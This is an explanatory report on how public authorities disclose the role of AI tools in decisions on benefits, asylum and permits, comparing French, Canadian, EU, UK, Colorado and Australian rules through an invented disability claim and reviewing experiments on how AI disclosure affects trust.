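# Disclosing the role AI played in an official decision

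## What can an authority say about AI's part in a decision?

An official decision is a decision by a public authority that affects a particular person's rights, benefits or status, such as refusing a disability benefit or granting a visa or building permit. Authorities increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) in these decisions, mostly to prepare material for an official and occasionally to decide without one. The person the decision is about, or the recipient, learns the result from a decision letter. In that letter, the authority can not mention AI at all, say only that it used AI, or explain what the AI did, what it produced and what a human then checked. This choice matters most in a refusal, because a recipient who thinks the authority made a mistake has to find out where.

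The number of such systems in use is uncertain. Public Law Project, a UK legal charity, had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making by 2025. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most benefits, has deployed digital tools since about 2022, and the public does not know their full extent. In the United States, the *Phase One Report* (2025) of the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology and Disability Benefits describes how the Social Security Administration already uses AI in deciding who counts as disabled.

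### The steps of a decision

Suppose someone claims a disability benefit. The authority collects the facts from the claim form and the medical records. Someone summarizes the file, looks up the policy that applies, and sorts the claim into a queue or flags it for closer scrutiny. Some offices also score claims for likely eligibility or risk of fraud. The authority then produces a recommendation, makes a decision and sends a letter with the reasons. Offices merge some of these steps and skip others, and software can do part or all of each.

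Officials already use AI tools for the early steps. ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*, a project description from a US association of government and industry technologists, describes a Social Security tool that turns the clinical text in applicants' health records into data, so that officials judging claims can find the relevant passages. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, describes two of its own tools in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the applicant's home country. Both use a large language model, a program that generates text, and both have since moved from pilot to routine use.

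For the later steps, the most useful list is in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains when federal departments must follow Canada's rules on automation. Its examples include sorting applications by complexity, estimating the probability of fraud, giving a client a score, and reviewing benefit applications to recommend approval or denial. Full automation means that the system makes the decision about the client on its own. Anything less is partial automation, which leads to an AI-assisted decision, one that an official makes using an AI output. A related term is the solely automated decision, which is taken without meaningful human involvement and can include a decision that an official approves without real review.

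The guide lists "drafting documents" among the activities that do not affect anyone's rights and so fall outside the rules. This is sensible for an internal memo but less obviously right for a refusal letter, where a fluent AI draft could give a reason the official never had.

Authorities also disagree about whether a summary is part of the decision. The Home Office says its tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". Under the Canadian guide, a decision is partially automated as soon as the system presents a summary to the officer who is deciding. Some evidence supports the Home Office: no caseworker interviewed after the pilot felt that the summary had influenced a decision, and a quality check on a sample of cases found similar results with and without the tool. But there were only 11 interviews, and people are bad at judging what influenced them. The pilot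 also found that caseworkers with the summary got through transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that this time would otherwise be spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers use the summary in place of the transcript. The summary could not speed up reading by showing them where to look, because the designers had left out references to the transcript. The Canadian view seems better for thinking about disclosure, because an official who reads a summary knows the case partly through it.

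### Task and degree

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a paper in engineering psychology, draws a useful distinction between what a machine does and how much of it the machine does. It names four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate each one to a different degree.

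In a benefits decision, fetching hospital records is acquisition, summarising and scoring are analysis, recommending and deciding are selection, and stopping a payment is implementation. One office might automate the fetching completely and leave the choice entirely to an official. Another might have software recommend refusals while an official reads every page. Both could accurately call their decisions "AI-assisted", but the risks to the applicant are quite different.

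The degree of AI involvement can also vary within a single task. A summariser could highlight passages in the full file, or it could produce two pages that the official reads instead of the file. A statement that AI "summarised your records" describes the AI's function but not its degree of involvement. To disclose that, the authority also has to say what the official still did.

Researchers have argued about how well such models fit real work. In a response to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach and argued that a mix of simplifying and elaborating it could meet some of Kaber's concerns. The dispute matters for disclosure because a workflow diagram that shows the official checking each summary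 against the file doesn't prove that anyone did so on a busy afternoon. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one reason to expect practice to differ from the diagram.

### Role, reasons and timing

An authority can give the reasons for a decision and, separately, describe the AI's role in it. The reasons are the facts and rules on which the outcome rests, whoever or whatever applied them. For example, the applicant can walk 200 metres and the rule sets the limit at 50. The account of the AI's role explains how those facts reached the decision-maker. A letter can give full reasons without mentioning AI, or describe the software carefully and give hardly any reasons. Only the reasons show what the applicant has to disprove, but the account of the role can show why a reason is wrong, for instance because the official never saw a document that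 contradicts it.

An authority can also disclose AI's role before or after the decision. Notice beforehand, perhaps on the claim form, gives the applicant time to act on it, for example by listing diagnoses on a cover sheet or asking that a person read a particular report. An explanation afterwards concerns one result, and the time limit for challenging that result has usually already started.

A public register of systems describes tools in general and contains nothing about any one person's case. Its readers are mostly journalists, researchers and lawyers. A register can make up for a decision letter that doesn't mention AI, but only if an adviser knows to consult it and the tool is listed. Counsel reports that the UK now requires every government department to file entries, but Illingworth found only one Home Office entry, about visitor visas, and none for either of the asylum tools. The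 ministry said that records "are being completed retrospectively".

### Ways to contest a decision

Contesting a decision means using one of four routes. In a request for correction, a person asks the authority to correct a wrong fact in its records or add a missing one. In an internal review, another official of the same authority looks at the decision again. On appeal, a tribunal or judge outside the authority reconsiders the case, often including the facts. In judicial review, a court examines whether the authority acted lawfully, and normally sends an unlawful decision back to the authority instead of making a new one.

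The names and order of review routes differ between countries. For UK disability benefits, the internal review is called mandatory reconsideration, as in UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a minister's written answer. For US disability benefits, a state agency gathers the medical evidence and makes both the initial decision and the reconsideration, according to the National Academies' *Disability Adjudication Policy* (2026). An administrative law judge comes next. Judicial review is the last resort in most systems. It may be a weak one for automated decisions, because the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considers it "not well-suited" to scrutinising them, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. A fact that dropped out of a file is usually a matter for the earlier routes, where someone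 can look at the document again.

### One refusal, five letters

In this invented example, Ruth Ellery claims a disability benefit because severe fatigue keeps her from working. The rule requires a diagnosed condition that explains the fatigue. The claim form covers what she can do in a day but not her diagnoses, which are in her 212 pages of medical records. Page 143 is a neurologist's letter diagnosing multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system that often causes fatigue. An AI tool summarizes the records in two pages and omits that diagnosis. The official compares the summary with a family doctor's report written before the neurologist's letter, finds nothing in either to explain the fatigue, and refuses the claim.

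Errors like this are plausible. In the Home Office pilot, specialists rejected 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete before caseworkers could use them. After the rollout, according to Illingworth, specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 (22%), though not necessarily for omissions. Robles (2026) reported in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that a congresswoman said some staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs see claims-processing tools produce incorrect information.

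Each version of Ellery's letter has the same paragraph on how to ask for a review or an appeal, and the same reasons. Only the lines about AI change. At level 0, silence, there are none:

> We have refused your claim. The medical evidence does not show a condition that would cause the fatigue you describe, so you do not meet rule 12.

Ellery knows that she has multiple sclerosis, so she knows that something is wrong, but she cannot know what. The official may have read the neurologist's letter and thought the disease too mild to matter, in which case she needs a stronger medical opinion. Or perhaps nobody read the letter, and she only needs to point to page 143. She may well spend weeks getting the medical opinion without knowing whether she needs it. Asylum applicants in the UK are in a similar position with AI. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the digital rights organisation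 Open Rights Group, found that the Home Office does not tell them when it uses AI to summarise their case.

Level 1 is a binary label, a statement that the authority did or did not use AI:

> We used artificial intelligence in handling your claim.

This sentence gives Ellery little more than a reason to ask a question. It would be equally true if software had sorted the incoming post or had refused the claim by itself. She may guess wrong and appeal against a decision "by a computer". The authority can then truthfully answer by naming the official who made the decision, without mentioning the missing diagnosis.

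Level 2 is role-specific disclosure, which states the task the AI performed:

> An AI tool summarised your medical records. An official read the summary and made the decision. The tool did not score your claim or recommend a result.

Now she knows at which step an error could have occurred, and she can ask for the summary. Writing these lines takes little effort because the authority can put the same ones in every letter from the same office, but that also means they contain nothing about her. A role statement can be even vaguer. In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a record of ministers' answers, the Home Office minister described the asylum summary tool as "an aid to case working". The minister also mentioned extracting and summarising, which is the part an applicant could use.

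Level 3 is case-level disclosure, which adds the AI's output in this person's case, how it affected the result, and what a human checked:

> An AI tool summarised your medical records. The enclosed summary lists two conditions, osteoarthritis of the knees and mild depression. The official relied on that list in finding that no condition explains your fatigue. The official compared the summary with your family doctor's report of March 2024 but did not open the hospital letters.

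Ellery needs no technical knowledge to use this. She reads a list of two conditions, sees that the most serious condition is missing, and learns that the official never opened the letter containing it. Illingworth points out that only someone who already knows what a summary should contain can see what it omits. That person is very often the applicant, but in UK asylum cases the applicant can neither see the summary nor correct it.

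These lines take more work to produce because the authority must keep the summary, record which documents the official opened, and link the output to a particular finding. It must also be willing to put "did not open the hospital letters" in writing, which many authorities would rather not do. If the record of the check is wrong, the letter will give her specific but false information.

Level 4, full system documentation, adds material about the tool itself:

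> The tool is RecordBrief, version 4.2. Our website has the tool's instructions and test results, our assessment of its risks, and the form we use to check its summaries. In our May tests, the tool left out a relevant diagnosis in 6 of every 100 files.

Ellery now learns that omissions are a known fault, which supports her account if the authority disputes it. Her adviser, who has forty similar clients, gains far more. So would a court or an auditor, because documentation can expose faults that no single decision letter, however detailed, would reveal. For example, the Home Office's marking form includes a score for relevance, which covers whether a summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low relevance score cannot by itself make a summary fail.

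This last level doesn't have to build on the others. An authority can publish hundreds of pages about a system and still send Ellery the silent letter. Even if she read all those pages, she couldn't tell whether anyone saw page 143.

### Two purposes of disclosure

An authority may disclose AI's role because a law or policy requires it to. An auditor can then easily verify success by looking for the required sentence or register entry. An authority may also disclose AI's role so that people can contest decisions. Success is then harder to verify, because it depends on whether the person who receives the decision letter can find the error and point it out before the deadline.

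If an authority only has to state that AI played a part, the binary label fully meets that duty but doesn't help Ellery. Conversely, an authority with no duty to mention AI might list in its reasons every diagnosis it took into account. Ellery would notice the missing diagnosis and send in the neurologist's letter, without ever learning that software had written the summary. She could correct her own case, but neither she nor the next applicant whose records passed through the tool would have reason to suspect it.

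## What does the law require authorities to disclose?

Whether Ruth Ellery's authority has to tell her about its summarising tool depends mostly on where she lives. Canada's federal rules cover such tools. The UK's new safeguards almost certainly don't, and Colorado's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, explicitly excludes them. Laws like these differ in what triggers the duty to disclose, what the authority must disclose, and whether it must do so without being asked. The last difference matters because a person who doesn't know that software played a part has no reason to ask about it.

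These duties come on top of any ordinary duty to give reasons.

### France: a mention, then details on request

France has one of the oldest and broadest laws of this kind. Article L. 311-3-1 of its code on relations between the public and the administration dates from 2016. It covers any individual decision taken "on the basis of" algorithmic processing, and requires the authority to say so explicitly in the decision. The person affected can then ask for the rules of the processing and the main features of how the authority applied them. According to *France* (Lanna, 2026), a survey of the country's law on automated decisions, authorities must also publish general information about their algorithms and disclose the source code.

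France's duty to disclose algorithmic processing is broad. According to the French government's guidance, data.gouv.fr's *L'obligation de mention explicite* (2020), algorithmic processing includes Excel workbooks and scoring grids on paper. The duty applies even if an official makes the final decision. The exceptions protect legal secrets, in matters such as national defence and the investigation of offences.

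The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) requires the notice to give the purpose of the processing and explain the right to ask for more information. The government's model wording begins, in English, "This decision was taken on the basis of algorithmic processing", and then gives the purpose, such as calculating the tax due. This requirement falls somewhere between a binary label and role-specific disclosure. How much the notice reveals depends largely on who drafts it, because "to summarise your medical records" and "to process your claim" both state a purpose, but only the first describes the system's role.

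A person who asks is entitled to four more things, in intelligible form:

- the degree and mode of the algorithm's contribution to the decision
- the data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters, and where relevant their weighting, as applied to this person's situation
- the operations the processing carried out

"Degree and mode" covers both how much the machine did and what it did. To answer honestly about degree in Ellery's case, the authority would have to disclose that the official relied on the summary without reading the hospital letters. The item about parameters suits a formula better than a language model, because an authority can list the points a housing score gives for each child but not the weights that made a summariser leave out page 143.

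If a French authority doesn't answer a request for an explanation within a month, the law treats its silence as a refusal. The applicant then has two months to go to the commission on access to administrative documents. The usual time limit for taking an administrative decision to court is also two months, so someone who waits for the explanation before deciding whether to sue may run out of time.

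The courts have also made the right hard to enforce. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, examined 163 judgments from June 2022 to August 2024 in which the article came up. They found only one in which a court annulled a decision because the mention was missing. All but two of the cases concerned social benefits, and most of those involved demands to repay money. The claimants suspected that a risk score had singled them out for inspection. The courts usually answered that the score had only selected the file, and that a sworn inspector had then made the decision, so the algorithm was not its "basis". In five cases, the judges faulted the claimant for not proving that an algorithm was involved, although the missing mention would have shown this.

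The Senate added the mention in 2016, against the government's wishes, because it thought that a right to ask would otherwise exist only in theory. Two years later, the Senate's law committee proposed making any decision without the mention void. The government accepted this only for solely automated decisions, arguing in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 10* that the mention could be a substantive safeguard only for those. The penalty has applied to them since July 2020. For all other decisions, judges have been free to treat the omission as a formality, and in 37 of the judgments they described the mention as little more than a means of using the right to request documents.

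A single lawyer brought about 90% of the cases, and the court database is incomplete, so the study is better evidence of how judges respond to one kind of argument than of how often authorities break the rule. But when members of the same research programme made their own requests about 14 public and private algorithms, they got only six substantive replies, and five of those were refusals. In the sixth, the public employment service supplied the source code of a tool for prioritising jobseekers' emails.

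### Canada: duties that grow with the stakes

The main Canadian text is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments but is not a statute. It covers systems that make an administrative decision or help an official make one. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, that help includes summarising a file for the officer, but the directive does not cover software that merely applies a fixed rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

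How much a department must disclose depends on the decision's impact. Before using a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels, from level I for decisions with little or no impact to level IV for those with very high and irreversible impact. At level I, the department need not give notice. From level II upwards, it must announce in plain language that an automated system will make the decision "in whole or in part", which amounts to a binary label. For higher-impact systems, it must also publish documentation about the system, and a human must make the final decision.

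Explanations follow a similar scale. For the least serious decisions, a department can publish a general explanation of common results on its website. For weightier ones, it has to send the client an explanation with every refusal of a benefit or service, without waiting for a request. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended criteria for what these explanations should contain, including the system's role. The criteria that entered the directive in 2023 are:

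- the role of the system in the decision-making process
- the training data and client data, their source, and how the department collected them
- the criteria the system used to evaluate the client's data, and the operations it applied
- the output, with any information the client needs to interpret it
- a justification of the decision, including the main factors behind it

The explanation must also tell the client how to challenge the decision.

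For Ellery, the output is the two-page summary. A department might describe it instead of enclosing it, but even a fair description would probably list only two of her three conditions. This is as close as any of these regimes comes to case-level disclosure. But the criteria don't expressly include what an official checked, so Ellery could learn that the summary left out her multiple sclerosis without learning that nobody had opened the hospital letters.

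The directive also covers less than its definitions suggest. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, provinces, or cities, so it wouldn't cover most building permits. It exempts systems from before April 2020 unless the department has significantly modified them. A department that ignores the directive faces internal consequences under the Financial Administration Act. Clients must be told about any existing ways to challenge a decision, but the directive itself gives them no remedy for a poor explanation.

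### The EU: from scores to explanations

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to both public authorities and companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a law authorises the decision, a contract makes it necessary, or the person has explicitly consented. An authority that makes such decisions must tell people so when it collects their data. Anyone who asks is also entitled, under article 15(1)(h), to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences.

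All of this depends on the word "solely", which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21). A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a private company. When she asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA gave her the number and a general outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the bank made the decision, not SCHUFA. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get an explanation, because the rule would not have covered SCHUFA and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

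The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office where software scores claims for likely eligibility and officials refuse nearly every claim with a low score. The score could count as an automated decision even though an official signs each letter. It is still debatable how closely officials must follow the score for it to count as a decision. In a commentary on the ruling, De Cooman identifies the meaning of "decision" in multi-stage profiling as one of the main controversies over article 22.

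Ducros and colleagues are cautious about whether *SCHUFA* would help the French claimants. The ruling makes the score a decision in its own right, but it doesn't treat the score and the refusal that follows as one decision. They suggest that claimants might do better to challenge the targeting itself. Ellery's case is harder still, because a summary doesn't estimate the probability of anything or reach a conclusion about her, even if the official draws on it more strongly than any bank draws on a credit score.

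In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome could be adequate. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

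This is a sensible standard for authorities too. Two sentences about the applicant's own data could meet it even if full system documentation did not. Unfortunately, the standard is tied to solely automated decisions, even though an official who relies on a score needs the same explanation as the applicant.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, goes beyond that limit. The European Commission's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the article, which entitles a person who asks to a clear explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if an official made the decision, as long as the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental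 rights. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include judging eligibility for public benefits and examining asylum and visa applications. The list doesn't include building permits.

A summarising tool could fall outside article 86 for two reasons. First, the article requires a decision "on the basis of" the output, and French judges have read nearly identical wording narrowly. Second, article 6 lets a provider treat a system on the list as not high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people. The provider of a summariser would have a strong incentive to claim this exemption.

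The date article 86 takes effect is also uncertain. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most rules for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the chapter III rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are in chapter III, so an authority can argue that no system counts as high-risk under article 86 until December 2027, and a court may have to settle the point.

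Chapter III also contains the duty to tell people that a high-risk system was used to help decide their case. So even on the literal reading, article 86 currently entitles people to an explanation, but nobody has to tell them that such a system was used. The French Senate tried to prevent this problem in 2016. Authorities may have still longer to comply for systems already in use. The French rights ombudsman's *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (Défenseur des droits, 2024) gives 2030 as the year when all the rules for Annex III systems will apply.

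### The UK: a strong duty with a narrow trigger

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten article 22 as articles 22A to 22D, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*. The lawyer Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, and describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

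Article 22C requires an authority that makes a significant decision by solely automated means to give the person affected information about it. The authority must also let the person put their side, get a human to intervene, and contest the decision. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so the definition could change without a new Act of Parliament.

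The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), refusing a benefit, visa or permit is a significant decision. For human involvement to be meaningful, the official needs the authority to change the result and enough training to understand the system's limits. The official must also consider the relevant data in each case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. The draft also tells organisations to record how the human was involved, which matters later for checking what they disclose.

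The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls for "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", not a repeat of the privacy notice. Someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender processed, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The organisation should give this information with the decision, without waiting to be asked, and explain how to challenge it. For fully automated refusals, this comes close to case-level disclosure. If the person challenges the decision, the organisation normally has a month to act.

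Ellery gets none of it, because an official read the summary, compared it with another document and made the decision. She could try to argue that this involvement wasn't meaningful, since the official never looked at the evidence that mattered. But the ICO's test starts with a system that makes a decision about a person, and the summariser only supplied text. She would also have to know about the tool before she could make the argument. If software had refused her claim by itself, she would have had a right to know why. But an authority would struggle to automate the decision lawfully, because her medical records are health data. Article 22B allows solely automated decisions on such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law requires or permits them and there is a substantial public interest.

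All of this guidance is provisional. The contents page of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice is due to follow. In its briefing *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which they don't have to do with ordinary guidance. But neither guidance nor a code can extend article 22C to decisions in which an official is meaningfully involved.

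### Colorado and two lighter regimes

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has a more promising trigger, because it covers decisions that humans make with the help of software. The bill, which replaces a broader AI law the state passed in 2024, applies when automated decision-making technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, for instance about a job, a loan, housing or public benefits. To meet that test, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending.

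Before using the technology, the organisation must give clear notice, which can be a prominent public posting or a nearby link. If the result is adverse, it has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name and version and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

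The 30-day description is role-specific disclosure, and people receive it without having to ask. How useful it will be depends on rules that the state attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The Act allows these rules to include standards for describing the technology's role in a way that consumers can understand. Without such standards, "our system assisted in evaluating your application" might be enough to comply. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so individuals cannot sue under it, and until 2030 an organisation will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

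The Act doesn't make clear whether it covers state agencies. Its duties fall on a "deployer", defined as a person doing business in Colorado, and the definition doesn't mention agencies. The Act's list of covered areas includes "essential government services and public benefits", which suggests that the legislature didn't mean to exclude every provider of them. But "doing business" and "commercially reasonable" are unusual terms to apply to a benefits office, and the duties are part of a consumer protection law. A private contractor that assesses eligibility for the state looks more clearly covered than the agency that hired it. Unless the rules or a court resolve this, it is safer to treat the Act as a model for the public sector than as a law that already governs it.

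Australia has chosen a much lighter duty. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and larger companies must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. They don't have to mention any of this in the decision letter. In the United States, the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on federal use of AI calls for human review and a chance to appeal where high-impact AI harms someone, but it dropped its predecessor's requirement to notify the people affected.

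### Where a summary falls

The table compares the main regimes, with a last column for a tool like Ellery's.

| Law | Trigger | What the person can learn | Automatic or on request | Covers a summary that an official reads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, L. 311-3-1 | Decision based wholly or partly on an algorithm | Purpose; then degree and mode, data, parameters, operations | Purpose automatic, the rest on request | Arguably, but courts read "basis" narrowly |
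| Canada, federal directive | System makes or supports a decision | Role, data, criteria, output, justification | Automatic with refusals, except at the lowest level | Yes |
| EU, GDPR | Solely automated decision, including a score that others draw strongly on | Logic and consequences | General notice automatic, explanation on request | Probably not |
| EU, AI Act article 86 | Decision based on a high-risk system's output | AI's role and main elements of the decision | On request | Only if the tool counts as high-risk |
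| UK, article 22C | Solely automated decision | How and why the system reached this result | Automatic | No, if an official really decides |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences a decision | AI's role; then system name, version and data types | Role automatic, the rest on request | No |

The UK and Colorado exclude the summary for different reasons. The UK excludes it because an official is involved, whatever the tool does. Colorado excludes it because of the type of tool, and an official's involvement would not be enough on its own. The Act's definition of automated decision-making technology leaves out tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review.

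The Colorado exclusion is odd because Ellery's summary would otherwise seem to meet the test. It was an important factor in the decision, and it affected the outcome, since the official would presumably have decided differently after seeing the neurologist's letter. But the tool falls outside the definition, so the question of material influence never arises. If the same software had added a line such as "evidence does not support the claim", the organisation would have been much more likely to owe her a description of the software's role. The summary could do just as much damage without that line, and the official would have less reason to suspect it.

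Elsewhere, the Act defines meaningful human review as review by someone who considers "relevant, available primary evidence" and doesn't default to the system's output. But this standard applies only when someone reconsiders a decision the Act already covers, so an official who makes the first decision from a summary doesn't have to meet it.

Colorado also excludes fraud prevention, so a score that selected someone for a fraud investigation might go unmentioned. Such scores have gone unmentioned in the French courts too, but because an inspector made the final decision. The Home Office's asylum summaries are a British example of the same gap in disclosure.

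None of the six regimes expressly requires an authority to tell the person affected what an official checked. The French rule on disclosing the "degree" of the algorithm's contribution comes closest. Under the UK's draft guidance, organisations should record the human's role, but article 22C gives the applicant no right to that record if the human's involvement was meaningful.

### Should there be a threshold?

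The case for a disclosure threshold is that people would stop reading disclosures if every use of AI required one. An official who handles a claim may now use AI to search for a file, translate a letter, correct spelling and sort incoming post. If all these uses had to be disclosed, every letter would contain a disclosure, and people would miss the few that mattered, such as a notice that a model had recommended refusal. Colorado excludes a long list of tools, from spell-checkers to spam filters, mostly to avoid this.

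Cost is another reason. Someone has to write each description, keep it accurate when the supplier updates the tool, and answer questions about it. Organisations also have to work out what a new rule means for them, and the ICO (2026) includes this familiarisation cost in the draft impact assessment for its guidance. A benefits office that makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year could reasonably prefer to spend the money on checking files. And where an official really does make the decision, they are responsible for it, they must give whatever reasons the law requires, and the decision is subject to the normal routes of appeal.

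France offers some support for this view. Its duty extends to spreadsheets, which makes it hard to take seriously in every case, and many French authorities apparently don't. A narrow duty that authorities obey could help applicants more.

But these arguments justify having a threshold better than they justify the ones in the UK and Colorado, neither of which depends on whether the tool could have caused the mistake. A human can be fully involved in a decision and still work from a faulty summary. The thresholds also give authorities a reason to describe a tool as mere support, and applicants can't dispute that description without information the authority doesn't have to provide.

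The cost argument is also weaker against role-specific disclosure than against case-level disclosure, because an office can reuse role-specific wording from letter to letter. The ICO's draft guidance even suggests a saving, which the regulator expects but has not measured, because people who get unclear explanations may bring challenges they would not otherwise need. Notice fatigue is likewise a stronger objection to "we use AI" than to a sentence that tells Ellery which of her documents the software summarised.

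Canada's threshold seems the most sensible of these. It doesn't require authorities to disclose spam filters or checks for blank fields on a form, but it still covers the two pages that Ellery's official read instead of 212. The impact levels also allow a department to say less about minor decisions. Authorities elsewhere could adopt the same threshold voluntarily, since none of these laws prevents them from telling applicants more than the minimum.

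## Does learning that AI was involved lower people's trust?

An authority may worry that applicants will trust it less if it tells them more about AI than the law requires. Experiments partly support this worry. People usually trust someone somewhat less if they learn that the person used AI for a task. But most of these experiments are about professors, managers and firms. Most of the experiments about governments instead measure how people feel about AI making official decisions at all.

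### Three kinds of experiment

Researchers could use three kinds of experiment to study how AI affects trust in the authority that refused Ruth Ellery's claim. In a disclosure experiment, everyone reads the same refusal from an official who used the same software, but only half of the letters mention the software. In a comparison experiment, researchers tell half the participants that an official assessed the claim and the other half that AI did. In an exposure experiment, AI makes real decisions about some participants and humans make them about others, and everyone later answers questions about AI in government.

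Only the disclosure experiment measures how much trust the authority would lose by adding a sentence about AI to its letters. Someone who strongly prefers human officials may rate AI badly in a comparison experiment, yet hardly react to a disclosure because they had already assumed a computer was involved. The control groups also differ. In the disclosure experiment, the control group has to guess who did the work because the letter doesn't say, while in a comparison experiment they are told that a human did it.

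Few experiments test the effect of disclosure on its own, even in journalism. The systematic review *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* found only ten studies that dealt with disclosure cues such as labels. These studies often changed the article's stated author at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change readers were reacting to.

### Admitting to AI use at work

The main evidence on disclosure comes from thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants, reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). Participants judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds, some of whom disclosed using AI. The tasks ranged from writing messages to analysing data and making art. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who didn't.

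*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a university news article, reports how much trust fell in three cases. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. These losses are large enough to matter to an organisation, but most of the trust remained.

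Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), an article for general readers, they suggest that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work seems less legitimate when its author draws attention to AI's part in it.

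Five of the experiments tested conditions that might prevent the loss of trust, but none did. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when the wording was gentler, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text. People who liked technology or thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some. Trust also fell when participants already knew that AI was involved, which is odd if disclosure works only by giving people information. Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure also draws attention to AI use and raises doubts about it.

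People trusted users most when their AI use stayed hidden, less when they disclosed it, and least when a third party revealed it. Some users therefore have a reason to conceal their AI use, depending on how likely they are to be found out.

A public authority that doesn't disclose its use of AI is probably more likely to be found out than a manager who writes one email with ChatGPT. The authority uses the same tool in thousands of cases, buys it through contracts, and has to answer questions from parliament and the courts. A single discovery also reveals that it didn't disclose the tool's role in any of those cases.

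In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked more closely at legitimacy. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a notice in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a moderate effect of a little under half a standard deviation. A replication found the same pattern.

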